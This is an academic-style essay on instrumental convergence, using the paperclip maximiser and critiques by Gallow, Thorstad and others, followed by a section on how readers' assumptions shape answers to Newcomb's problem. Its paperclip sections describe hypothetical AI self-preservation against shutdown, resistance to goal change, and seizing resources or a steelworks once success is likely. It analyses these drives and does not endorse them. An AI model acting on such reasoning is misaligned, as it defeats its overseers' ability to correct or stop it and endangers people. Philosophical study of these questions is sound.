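In a ten-minute lecture in 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that even a robot that wanted only to play chess would try to stop people turning it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies "drives" because they appear unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom's list is similar: surviving, keeping one's final goal, improving one's own mind, and getting better technology and more resources. We can derive the main items for a paperclip maximiser from the rule that it chooses the act with the highest expected number of paperclips. Suppose it makes 1,000 a day and expects to run for ten more years, and ignore how long each paperclip lasts.

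The maximiser will make 3.65 million more paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone turns it off today. If someone were going to turn it off, it would therefore melt down a million finished paperclips to build a lock for its power switch, provided the lock was sure to work. However, it would let another machine replace it if that machine would make more paperclips, say 2,000 a day. It could also protect its goal by copying itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, suggests that an agent would spread its copies out so that losing one mattered less. It would still want to preserve itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies' commitment.

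If a programmer offered to make the maximiser want staples instead, it would refuse, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Both would judge the change by their present goals, and for the maximiser, accepting would mean 3.65 million fewer paperclips.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to the claim that agents will protect their goals from change. An agent might have a goal about its own goal, such as having a blank one in its memory. Its goal might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part would help. Or it might deter attackers by coming to value revenge for its own sake and letting them see this. The exact goal also matters. A chess robot whose goal was a high number in its win counter could raise the number directly and stop playing.

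Self-improvement can mean giving up output now for more later. Suppose the maximiser makes 1,000 paperclips a day, but could stop work for a year to redesign itself and then make 2,000 a day. Over ten years, including the year of redesign, it would make 6.57 million paperclips, compared with 3.65 million without the redesign. The redesign is worthwhile if the maximiser expects to run for more than two years. But a careless change might alter its goal, so Omohundro expects such an agent to study itself closely before changing anything.

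The paperclip maximiser always prefers more paperclips, and it can make more of them with more steel and energy. A tonne of steel makes about a million, so the maximiser would take a tonne from anybody unless doing so would prevent more than a million paperclips from being made, for example by starting a fight it might lose. Bostrom argued similarly that an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate people who might threaten it.

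### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that because these means would help many agents, many agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about robbing a bank. Thorstad could use the money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

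Even for an agent with a single goal, the drawbacks of getting something useful can outweigh the benefits. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its mind or gather resources, the milk would arrive later. Some reply that a superintelligence could get these things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that there are few without knowing something about its desires.

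Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom wrote of increasing the chances that an agent will realise its goal, which suits goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. The maximiser's goal has no finishing point, so the derivation above used the expected number of paperclips instead.

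### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Bostrom used instrumental convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow tests this with an agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A number D(W) represents how well each possible world W satisfies her desires, where a world includes what she chooses as well as what results. Gallow treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions:

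1. We expect her to like every world equally.
2. Values above that common average are as likely as values equally far below it.
3. Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Sia is instrumentally rational, so she chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

If Sia chooses only once, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would destroy her. When there are n acts to choose from, Gallow looks for a bias, which means that Sia chooses some act with a probability above 1/n. She can be biased towards an act and still be unlikely to choose it. Similarly, people who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

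Gallow finds that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low than the value of a single world. Suppose the value Sia gives each world, D(W), follows a normal distribution, and she can choose one of two acts with certain results or a coin toss between two other worlds. She will choose each of the certain acts about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent.

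This gives Bostrom little support. An agent that improves its mind can't foresee what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the result of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. In his example, Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, and then chooses between prizes a and b. She will certainly choose a if she changes her desires, and whichever prize she now prefers if she keeps them. She may also care about whether her desires change, so getting a with her old desires and getting a with new ones are separate worlds. Suppose she ranks the three worlds she could end up in from 3 (best) to 1 (worst), and all six rankings are equally likely.

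| Keep desires, get a | Keep desires, get b | Change desires, get a | Sia's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | keep |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | keep |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | keep |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | keep |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | change |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | change |

The agent keeps her desires in four of the six cases, so her probability of keeping them is 2/3 instead of 1/2. The bias arises because keeping her desires gives her two chances of reaching her favourite world, while changing them gives her one. It would disappear if somebody took away prize b as punishment for refusing the change, since each act would then lead to a single world.

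Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Wanting to preserve her desires might lead Sia to resist people who wanted to turn her off and alter her. But he doubts that this makes catastrophe likely, because people who threaten her desires in one way may help satisfy them in another.

The same mechanism produces a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. Each day she can take that day's prize or wait, but she must take the last if she reaches it. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. This is true whether she picks a complete plan and sticks to it or predicts her later choices and works backwards from them.

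A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. He adds that eliminating humanity might leave her with fewer choices, since dealing with other agents requires making decisions. The bias toward more choices can also conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance. In an online discussion of his draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow notes that a path with many later choices may also leave more to chance, and that it is hard to say which bias is stronger.

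Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's claim weakly at best. He invites anyone who objects to his way of drawing desires at random to propose a better one. The third condition seems the most doubtful, because most recognisable goals violate it. If we learn how much a paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips, we can tell that it values a world with a million and one slightly more. If we drew only from goals of the form "as many of some material object as possible", nearly all of them would make steel, energy or some other resource useful, and the tie between two acts would often disappear. Gallow's results therefore show that the derivation depends on the kind of goal the agent has, but they don't refute it for the maximiser.

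### Options and power

Other philosophers have tried to replace the list of means with the single idea of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also draws utilities at random, and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may be of little use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether an army or a laboratory would give it more power depends on what it wants to do.

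Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could do at least as well as it could from any other position, unless it cares how it gained that power, as Sia might.

Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and colleagues represent an agent's environment as a set of states with a reward for each, and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one act leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, it is the better choice under at least as many reassignments as the other. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so shutting down usually leads to a smaller set of futures than the alternative. Turner and colleagues inferred that most such agents would avoid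 shutdown.

Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, and so would treat them like a single shutdown state. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting options. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would not enter Dreamland however many states it contained, because it could make no paperclips there.

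### Rival aims and the chance of success

Unlike the maximiser, an agent may have several final goals, and survival can serve one while harming another. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that we can't predict whether such an agent will protect itself unless we know all its goals and how much weight each has. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips but also cares about human welfare. If carrying on would cause a catastrophe, its concern for people is a reason to let them turn it off, even though it would make fewer paperclips.

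The case for seizing resources also depends on the agent's chance of success. Suppose a maximiser can either work for its owner and make 100,000 paperclips or try to seize a steelworks. If it succeeds, it will make 10 million, but if it fails, the owner will turn it off before it makes any. If the probability of success is p, the attempt yields an expected p × 10,000,000 paperclips, which exceeds 100,000 only if p is above 1 per cent. The maximiser should therefore work for its owner while p is below 1 per cent and attempt the seizure once p rises above it.

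### An agent content with one hundred paperclips

An agent facing the same choice might instead want only that at least 100 paperclips exist at midnight. Its utility is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so its expected utility is the probability of reaching 100. If working for the owner is sure to produce them, that option has an expected utility of 1, while trying to seize the steelworks has an expected utility of p. The agent should therefore stay at work unless it is certain to win, in which case it is indifferent.

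The rest of the derivation changes too. At 1,000 paperclips a day, the agent needs 2.4 hours and about 100 grams of steel. A year of redesign would make it miss the deadline. It has a reason to survive until the paperclips are ready, but after that, if it is certain they will last until midnight, it loses nothing by being turned off. It would also have no objection to a programmer who offered to make it want staples, unless it expected that it would then melt the paperclips down for material. But it would have no reason to cooperate either, since every act would be worth exactly 1.

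The agent can rarely be certain that it has enough paperclips, though. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly, and a second count would make it 99.99 per cent sure. If it has nothing else to do, it should count again. It should then make some spare paperclips, install a guard and keep looking for further precautions, because each one slightly raises the probability of success. An agent that wants only a limited number of paperclips can therefore keep taking precautions indefinitely.

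A small competing aim would be enough to stop the agent from counting again. If each extra hour of running lowers its utility by 0.001, a second count that takes an hour and adds only 0.0009 isn't worthwhile. Its designers could also make it accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. It would then need no further precautions, although it could still take them.

*Instrumental convergence* (2020), an online introduction, limits the thesis to agents whose final goals are unbounded. But its example is a computer that converts the whole Earth into hardware to solve one very hard mathematical problem. That goal is complete once the computer has a solution, so it needs the hardware because the problem is difficult, not because it wants ever more solutions. Time limits matter as well. An agent that wanted 100 paperclips to exist for ever would have a lasting reason to survive,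 because it would have to keep protecting them from rust and thieves.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" to distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time it stops taking the means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

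A LessWrong discussion of the paper, also called *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants to finish the wall, so according to Southan and his co-authors she is never instrumentally irrational. Southan explains in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that he isn't predicting that agents will abandon their goals, only denying that it is irrational to do so.

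The requirement to take the means or give up the end offers him some support, since a person can satisfy it by giving up the end. Ferrero (2012) also notes in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the standard examples of incoherence concern attitudes held at the same time. It isn't obvious that rationality also restricts how attitudes may change over time.

The critic who retold Marian's story answers that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows that pressing it is necessary. Means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, not failing to get the result, so it doesn't matter that she has stopped caring by the time the wall is left unfinished. This seems right, since on the first day she is like the shopper who intends to buy groceries but doesn't intend to get on her bike.

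Marian could avoid this incoherence by giving up the goal before deciding about the button. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how she judges the future. Several commenters illustrate this with an agent that can either make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow, or make ten today and change its goal so that it makes ten cakes tomorrow.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
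|---|---|---|
| It counts only today's results | 10 | 10 |
| It judges both days by today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| It judges each day by that day's goal | 20 | 20 |

An agent has a reason to refuse the change only if it judges both days by today's goal. An agent that judged each day by that day's goal would be indifferent here, and one commenter points out that it would prefer to switch to a very easy goal. Southan says his argument doesn't require the agent to be short-sighted or to ignore its present goal. He suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still consider a failure irrelevant if it happens after the goal is gone.

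A paperclip maximiser can't reason like this, because it wants there to be more paperclips whether or not it will still want them. Gandhi likewise wants people to stay alive, including those he would stop caring about if he took the pill. Southan observes that someone who thinks killing is wrong may have a moral reason to keep his goals, and that an argument for instrumental convergence can't assume there are moral truths. But Gandhi's reasoning requires only that he wants fewer deaths and can predict what he would do after taking the pill. An agent that wanted paperclips only for as long as it went on wanting them would lose nothing by giving up the goal. A reason to keep one's goal therefore follows from wanting the future to be a certain way, but not from having a goal at all.

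## Human assumptions that enter through the setup

A paperclip maximiser by definition never loses interest in paperclips, but many readers expect it to, as people often do with their own projects. Philosophers can stipulate the facts of an invented case, but readers still judge it using expectations formed by dealing with other people, and some of these expectations change the verdict. One way to expose such an assumption is to change only the feature it concerns, keep the payoffs the same, and see whether the reader's answer changes.

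### How people answer Newcomb's problem

Nozick put Newcomb's problem to many friends and students. Almost all of them thought the right choice was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Later counts vary widely. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. These readers had just seen an argument for each choice in Gardner's column, and only those who cared enough wrote in. *Thought experiment 14* (Edmonds, 2025) reports that 53.5 per cent of the 31,854 voters in a 2016 *Guardian* poll chose one box. Edmonds had argued in the newspaper for taking two boxes, and Ahmed for taking one.

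Philosophers lean the other way. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers from a 2020 survey, in which 39.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 per cent one box, and 30.8 per cent gave some other answer. These are shares of the 1,071 who answered. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by specialism, finds a much larger majority for two boxes among decision theorists. Members of LessWrong favour one box even more strongly, according to another post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*

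| Respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Scientific American* letters, 1973 | 148 | 60% | 25% |
| LessWrong survey, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The figures for decision theorists could mean that training corrects a mistake, or that people who already find the causal argument convincing are more likely to become decision theorists. The surveys also do not record what people took the predictor to be or whether they accepted the stipulations, so two people who gave the same answer may have been solving different problems.

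### Acting as if the choice could change the past

Some one-boxers may assume, without noticing, that their choice influences what the predictor did. Their choice would then be consistent with CDT, which recommends one box to anyone whose credence in such an influence is above 0.001.

In the earliest controlled study, in 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson found that 17 of their 19 participants took one box, but some may have thought that their choice acted backwards on the prediction. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program, partly to rule out this belief. 65 per cent of people still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they don't believe they can. They found a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where many people defect if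 they know whether the other player cooperated or defected, but cooperate if they don't know.

Their diagnosis assumes that only an influence on the box could justify taking one box. An evidential decision theorist denies this, and she can leave the $1,000 behind without any magical belief, even a tacit one. The experiment therefore shows that many people one-box when the story contains an ordinary mechanism, but not why they do.

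*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two larger online experiments. A game show offers the participant $1,000, which she can take or refuse. A machine that has made 2 million predictions without error has already paid $1 million into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84.8 per cent of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to taking one box. In the second, 66.3 per cent of 92 people took the $1,000.

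The experimenters had made three changes. They added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects before the show. They recruited people through a different website. They also asked questions about all four possible outcomes, whereas the first experiment had asked only about the two in which the machine is right. The paper attributes the difference in results mainly to the questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and still found that most participants chose one box. It suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and stop doing so once they have worked out what they would receive if the machine were wrong.

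This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. They introduced the three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. Asking only about correct predictions may nudge people towards one box, as the paper argues, but asking about mistakes by a machine that has never made any may nudge them towards two. Each experiment also excluded more than 70 per cent of its recruits for failing attention checks or comprehension questions. The results are stronger evidence that presentation affects people's answers than that most people really favour taking both boxes.

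The paper also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past. Many people prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future. If two-boxers ignore the prediction because it is in the past, they might be expected to have this preference more often than one-boxers. In the second experiment, however, 38 per cent of two-boxers had it, compared with 42 per cent of one-boxers.

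A simpler check uses Edmonds's supposition that the far side of the opaque box is glass and that a friend standing there can see inside. The friend would surely advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty, so the advice gives an evidential decision theorist no evidence about its contents. The payoffs haven't changed either, so she has no reason to change her answer. A one-boxer who switches on hearing of the friend was probably thinking of the contents as unsettled.

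Newcomb proposed his own check, in which the predictor puts a slip of paper with a whole number on it in the opaque box, and the decider gets the million only if the number is prime. The decider's choice can't change whether a given number is prime. Nozick answered that someone who believes in backward causation can accept this, since she thinks her choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime.

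Edmonds gave up two-boxing because he came to doubt that causes must precede their effects. The philosopher Huw Price persuaded him that quantum mechanics at least allows backward causation. Price also holds that a cause is just a means to an end, so if one-boxing gets Edmonds the million, it counts as a cause of the million being there. The physics matters less than it seems to, because backward causation could be possible without playing any part in this prediction. But Edmonds could still accept CDT and take one box if he thought there was even a one in 500 chance that it did. Price's definition goes further, but it needs a limit. People who abstain in the smoking lesion problem also get cancer less often, and Price would have to explain why abstaining doesn't "get" them their health in the same sense.

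### The feeling that the choice is open

While people deliberate, both acts seem possible to them. Someone who takes this feeling as proof that nobody could know what she will do may reject the predictor as impossible, or may hope to outwit it by changing her mind at the last moment. Yet people often predict what other people and animals will do, and nobody finds this mysterious. In a comment on the blog post *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), Jim Buck notes that he can predict that his dog will chase a stick, and supposes that a superior being might find him just as predictable.

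Phil Goetz proposes a test for this assumption in the LessWrong post *A note on hypotheticals*. He replaces the person with a computer program, which nobody expects to surprise a predictor that has read its code. He thinks people would then be much quicker to say that one should write a program that takes one box.

The replacement also changes when the decision happens. If a programmer writes her program before the predictor reads it, even CDT recommends a one-boxing program, just as it recommends binding oneself to one box before the prediction. To keep the original timing, the predictor must forecast which program she will write and fill the box accordingly before she starts writing. The evidential and causal arguments then conflict as before, even though the program that opens the boxes has no sense of freedom. Someone who recommends a one-boxing program in the first version and a two-boxing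 program in the second is responding to the order of events.

Goetz adds that his test is fair only if Newcomb's problem isn't really about free will, but for some people it is. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote to *Scientific American* that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He expected to find the opaque one empty, but he would at least have delivered "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". He thought anyone who took only the opaque box would show that they were willing to be a slave for a million dollars.

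Asimov's letter introduces a goal that the stipulations were supposed to exclude. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it recommends that he take both boxes only if the gesture is worth more than $979,000 to him, as perhaps it was. But taking one box could also prove the predictor wrong, and Nozick noticed that nobody had written in to recommend it on the grounds that it would either win the million or show that the predictor was fallible. Asimov must therefore have valued the refusal to be bought, over and above the chance to prove the predictor wrong. One could test this by having him choose on behalf of a hospital that would receive the money. If he then took one box, his first answer was about his dignity and has no bearing on how well either theory selects means to an end.

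### Doubt about the stipulated odds

In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions. A predictor that was right only 97 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run, so a cautious reader might not trust Omega to be any better than that. This caution doesn't change what either theory recommends, since 97 per cent is still far above EDT's threshold for one-boxing and CDT doesn't use the figure.

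Doubts about the rest of the story can matter. Someone might suspect a swindle in which the opaque box is always empty. Let c be her credence in the swindle, and suppose that if there is none, the predictor's accuracy is R. According to EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is then:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = (1 − c) × (2R − 1) × M − K

If R is 0.9, this is positive unless she is more than 99.875 per cent sure that she is being swindled. So a person who takes both boxes because the visible $1,000 feels safer is probably not following EDT with a reasonable level of suspicion. We could test whether distrust explains her choice by letting her watch a lawyer open the boxes of the last 50 players.

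In 2014 the philosopher Dilip Ninan used the opposite suspicion, that the choice does affect the box's contents, to explain why people are drawn to taking one box. He argued that anyone in such a strange situation should have at least a little credence that her choice makes a difference, and that CDT itself then favours one box. In support, he pointed out that people don't feel the same attraction in medical cases like the smoking lesion, where the evidence has the same structure but nobody is tempted to think that abstaining could remove a gene.

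Changing the prizes is a good way to detect such doubts. Slate reports Nozick's remark that even resolute two-boxers take one box if the transparent box holds only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers take both if it holds $900,000. He inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument, but this doesn't follow. With $1 in the transparent box, a causal theorist should take one box if she gives one chance in a million to the idea that her choice affects the other box's contents, and she can be that unsure of the story without doubting CDT. With $900,000 in the transparent box, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above 95%, so an evidential theorist who thinks the predictor is right nine times in ten should take both.

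Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that commentators keep repairing the story by adding a hidden cause or, in one case, by suspecting "very cleverly arranged cheating". He considers the link between the choice and the box's contents to be science fiction that nobody is entitled to explain. He compares the problem to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs for ever yet returns to its start, and concludes that neither choice is right.

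Slezak is correct that a reader who suspects cheating is no longer considering the problem as stated. But a stipulation about what the decider believes is harder to follow than one about what the boxes contain, because people can't become certain of something on request. Slezak's comparison with Escher also fits only some predictors. A predictor using Neal's group statistics can correctly predict about 77 per cent of choices in an ordinary population without any impossible link, and EDT and CDT already disagree at that accuracy if the decider doesn't know which group she belongs to.

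### Motives read into the predictor

The predictor looks like a judge because it hands out money according to how people respond to temptation. Readers may feel that it is rewarding restraint, or that taking the second box would be greedy. Nozick suggested a more neutral predictor, a graduate student from another planet checking a theory of human psychology. He also allowed that the predictor might be God, which is how Asimov interpreted it.

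How the setup is read can affect the answer in either direction. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* considers whether to cultivate a disposition to take one box in case such a predictor ever turns up. The post rejects the idea because a predictor that believes greed is good seems just as likely. Suppose half of all such predictors pay the million to people they expect to take one box, and half to people they expect to take both, with equal accuracy. Either disposition then has an expected payout of half a million dollars, before counting the extra $1,000 that two-boxers collect, so both theories favour taking both boxes.

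This is reasonable to say about beings nobody has met, but it doesn't apply to a decider in Newcomb's problem, who already knows the rule for filling the box. Even for someone who is only guessing at the rule, it holds only if the odds are almost exactly even. With R at 0.9, EDT recommends one box again once their credence in the greed-loving predictor falls below about 0.4994.

Religious belief may also give people a motive to take one box. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that among philosophers with an opinion, theists mostly take one box, while atheists tend to take both. Theists may find it easier to imagine a being with perfect foresight, or may feel that they should trust it. The correlation is only 0.125, though, so religious belief explains very little of the disagreement. Edmonds compares the problem to John Calvin's doctrine that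 God has already decided whom to save, and that a virtuous life is the best sign of having been chosen but doesn't cause it. The structure is similar, but a Calvinist may have other reasons to live virtuously, so her good behaviour wouldn't show that she reasons like a one-boxer.

Changing who receives the money can reveal whether a decider assumes that the predictor is testing for greed. Suppose that whatever she takes goes to a charity of her choice, and that she cares only about how much it receives. The payoffs are the same, but leaving $1,000 behind no longer shows restraint. If she took one box when the money was hers but takes both now, she had been responding to how greedy taking both would look, not to the payoffs.

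### What counts as a paperclip

Readers also have to supply assumptions about the paperclip maximiser, starting with what its goal means. In its utility formula, N(o) is the number of paperclips, but the idea of a paperclip comes from people who use them in offices. Someone has to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. A tonne of steel makes about a million ordinary paperclips, or a billion if a milligram of bent wire is enough.

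The definition of a paperclip can affect whether people are useful to the maximiser. If a paperclip is anything of the right shape, the maximiser needs only material and energy. But if an object counts only once a human has used it to hold sheets of paper together, the maximiser also needs paper and people to do the clipping. It might treat them very badly, but it would have a reason to keep some of them alive. The usual story, in which it takes everyone apart for raw materials, relies on defining a paperclip by its shape.

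The verb matters as much as the noun. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, describes a machine with the goal of "getting" as many paperclips as possible, which it does by collecting, buying and stealing them as well as by making them. Bostrom's machine of 2003 makes them, and the standard definition requires only that they exist. Suppose the machine has one day and three possible uses for it:

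| Act | Extra paperclips in existence | Extra paperclips it owns | Extra paperclips it has made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal 1,000 from a warehouse | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Make 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Help another factory make 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants paperclips to exist helps another factory make them. An agent that wants to own paperclips steals them from that factory, and one that wants to have made them itself keeps making its own. Only the first is the paperclip maximiser as philosophers define it, though the second is closer to how people imagine it.

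Chen reports that Bostrom wanted the example to correct a human picture of superintelligence as a clever maths nerd or a hostile organisation's weapon. Bostrom saw the danger in a powerful nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense". This phrase can suggest that the maximiser has misunderstood an instruction, so Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay on a computer game based on the example, asks how likely it is that such an advanced AI would remain unable to interpret its creators' intentions.

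A maximiser with a complete record of what its designers meant would not misunderstand them. It could predict exactly which paperclips they would consider absurd, but it would still make them if they counted as paperclips under the test it uses to compare outcomes. That test determines what "paperclip" means for the maximiser, and it need not match any dictionary definition. Whether a system that people actually trained would end up with such a test is a separate question about how it acquires its goals.

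### Greed, boredom and capitalism

Rhizome calls the paperclip maximiser "a horror story about accumulation", a reading it credits to others. In Frank Lantz's paperclip game, the player clicks a button to make paperclips, sells them, invests the proceeds in machinery and eventually converts the universe into paperclips. The essay interprets this as the self-knowledge that rich countries repress, and criticises Bostrom for not extending his worries to the economic system behind the race to build AI.

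The comparison has some force. Competing firms may all have to expand whether or not their owners want to, so an economy can keep producing more of something that nobody values for its own sake. But a capitalist wants paperclips for the money. Suppose they cost one cent each to make, and buyers will pay two cents for the first million each day and nothing for any more. A firm would stop at a million, but the maximiser would carry on, giving the surplus away if it needed the warehouse space. According to the essay, players have to retrain themselves to pursue paperclips instead of wealth, which suggests that they began by assuming the maximiser wanted money.

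Greed is also the wrong word because a greedy person wants things for himself, whereas the maximiser would give all its paperclips to a rival that could use them to produce one more paperclip.

Rhizome ends by giving the AI a more attractive motive. It argues that an AI clever enough to take over would almost certainly recognise the value of an intelligence so different from its own, and would see humanity as a resource to harness. The claim about resources could be true of a maximiser as long as human labour was the most efficient way to get paperclips. The claim about value assumes that the maximiser shares our curiosity. Offering the AI a machine that does all the work people do and makes one more paperclip a year would separate the two motives. A maximiser would accept, but an agent that valued human minds for their own sake would hesitate.

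Boredom is harder to keep out, because a person who imagines making a billion paperclips soon gets tired of it. Replacing the paperclips with lives saved tests whether this affects her judgement. Few people think that an agent devoted to saving lives would lose interest after the billionth. The two goals have the same structure, so anyone who expects only the paperclip maximiser to give up is relying on her own opinion of paperclips. Readers' own values also affect their judgement when Yudkowsky's payoffs make them indignant about trading lives for two paperclips.

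### Where the agent ends

People have one body each and seldom have to ask which of several beings they are, so it is easy to assume wrongly that the maximiser has the same kind of self. Suppose two identical machines run the same maximiser in the same factory, and the operator is going to erase one of them. Either machine could make sure that the operator erases the other by using up enough steel for ten paperclips. A human twin might give up a great deal to survive, but the maximiser shouldn't give up the steel for even one paperclip, because the factory's output will be the same whichever machine survives.

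The boundary of the self does not affect what the maximiser wants, but it can affect what the maximiser thinks it can bring about. Leslie counts his double's act as something he can bring about, whereas a maximiser that followed CDT would treat its copy's act as a fact about the world, even though it valued the copy's paperclips as much as its own.

Both matters come up if the maximiser faces Newcomb's boxes. Suppose the transparent box holds 1,000 paperclips, and the predictor makes 1,000,000 and puts them in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing. The maximiser wants paperclips to exist and doesn't care who has them, so it would have no reason to take the transparent box if those 1,000 would survive on the table. This makes one of the old stipulations essential, that the transparent box burns up if left behind.

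Suppose the predictor works by simulating the maximiser, and the maximiser has credence s that it is the simulation. If it is real, taking one box costs 1,000 paperclips. If it is the simulation, its choice decides whether the predictor makes a million real ones. By CDT it should take one box when:

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

This holds whenever s is above 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. Neal's simulation argument has the same threshold, but Neal had to assume that a simulated person wants the real one to be rich. The argument for the maximiser doesn't need a similar assumption, because the maximiser's goal already covers real paperclips wherever they are and whoever brings them about.

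A decider might instead care only about money that she will spend herself. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing once the predictor has its forecast, so she gains nothing from either choice. If she is real, two-boxing gives her another $1,000. The table compares her with the maximiser and with a decider who values a dollar for her real counterpart a tenth as much as a dollar for herself.

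| What the decider wants | Effect of one-boxing if real | Effect of one-boxing if simulated | CDT recommends one box when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paperclips | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | s > 0.001 |
| Money she will spend herself | −1,000 | 0 | never |
| The same, plus a tenth of her counterpart's money | −1,000 | +100,000 | s > 0.01 |

All three deciders follow CDT and may have the same credence that they are simulated, but they can still disagree about the boxes because they have different ends. A reader who finds the simulation argument obvious has probably thought of the simulated person and the real one as a single "me" who will enjoy the million. That reader has given the decider a concern for her counterpart that is not in the story. This concern affects only the causal argument. EDT recommends one box to all three if the predictor is reliable, because even a real decider's choice is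 evidence about what is in the box.

### Treating every mind as a maximiser

Someone who has learned not to see the maximiser as a person can make the opposite mistake of seeing every mind as a maximiser, because the theory describes one. A machine that only bends the wire it receives into paperclips may make 1,000 a day, as a maximiser would with the same supply of wire. But if the wire feeder jams, the simple machine stops, whereas a maximiser looks for another source of wire. The arguments about survival and resources apply to an agent that chooses its acts by their effect on the number of paperclips, and a high output is poor evidence that an agent chooses this way.

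We can always find a utility function that fits what an agent has done, but attributing a goal to the agent is informative only if it predicts choices we haven't yet seen. Suppose a man makes paperclips on weekdays and straightens them out on Sundays. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever he did each day and 0 to everything else, he counts as a perfect maximiser, but we can't use this function to predict what he will do on a public holiday.

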